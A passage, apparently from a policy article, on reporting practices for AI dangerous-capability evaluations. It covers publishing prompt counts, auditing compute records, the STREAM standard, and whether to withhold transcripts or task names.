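Publishing counts takes little effort, and storing logs costs little compared with running the models. Staff time is the larger expense. Developers often test models under intense time pressure before a release, and McCaslin and colleagues deliberately avoided requirements that would add much work to a rigorous evaluation. Registration could also discourage the open-ended search for better prompts that a dangerous-capability test needs. A developer can avoid this problem by searching freely, counting the prompts it tries, and registering only the final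 test.

Companies have stronger reasons to keep compute records private, because the records could reveal the size of an upcoming model or the direction of the company's research. An auditor bound by confidentiality could inspect the records and publish only whether they match the reported number of runs. Readers would have to trust the auditor, so the auditor should not depend on the company for future work.

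Developers can justify withholding transcripts because they may contain working exploits or laboratory instructions, but this rarely justifies withholding the number of attempts. STREAM allows developers to leave sensitive details out of a public report if they give those details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then states publicly what it could confirm. Success counts for named tasks could occasionally help an attacker, for instance by showing that a particular flaw is worth 50 more tries. Replacing the task names with numbers removes most of that risk and still lets readers calculate every score.
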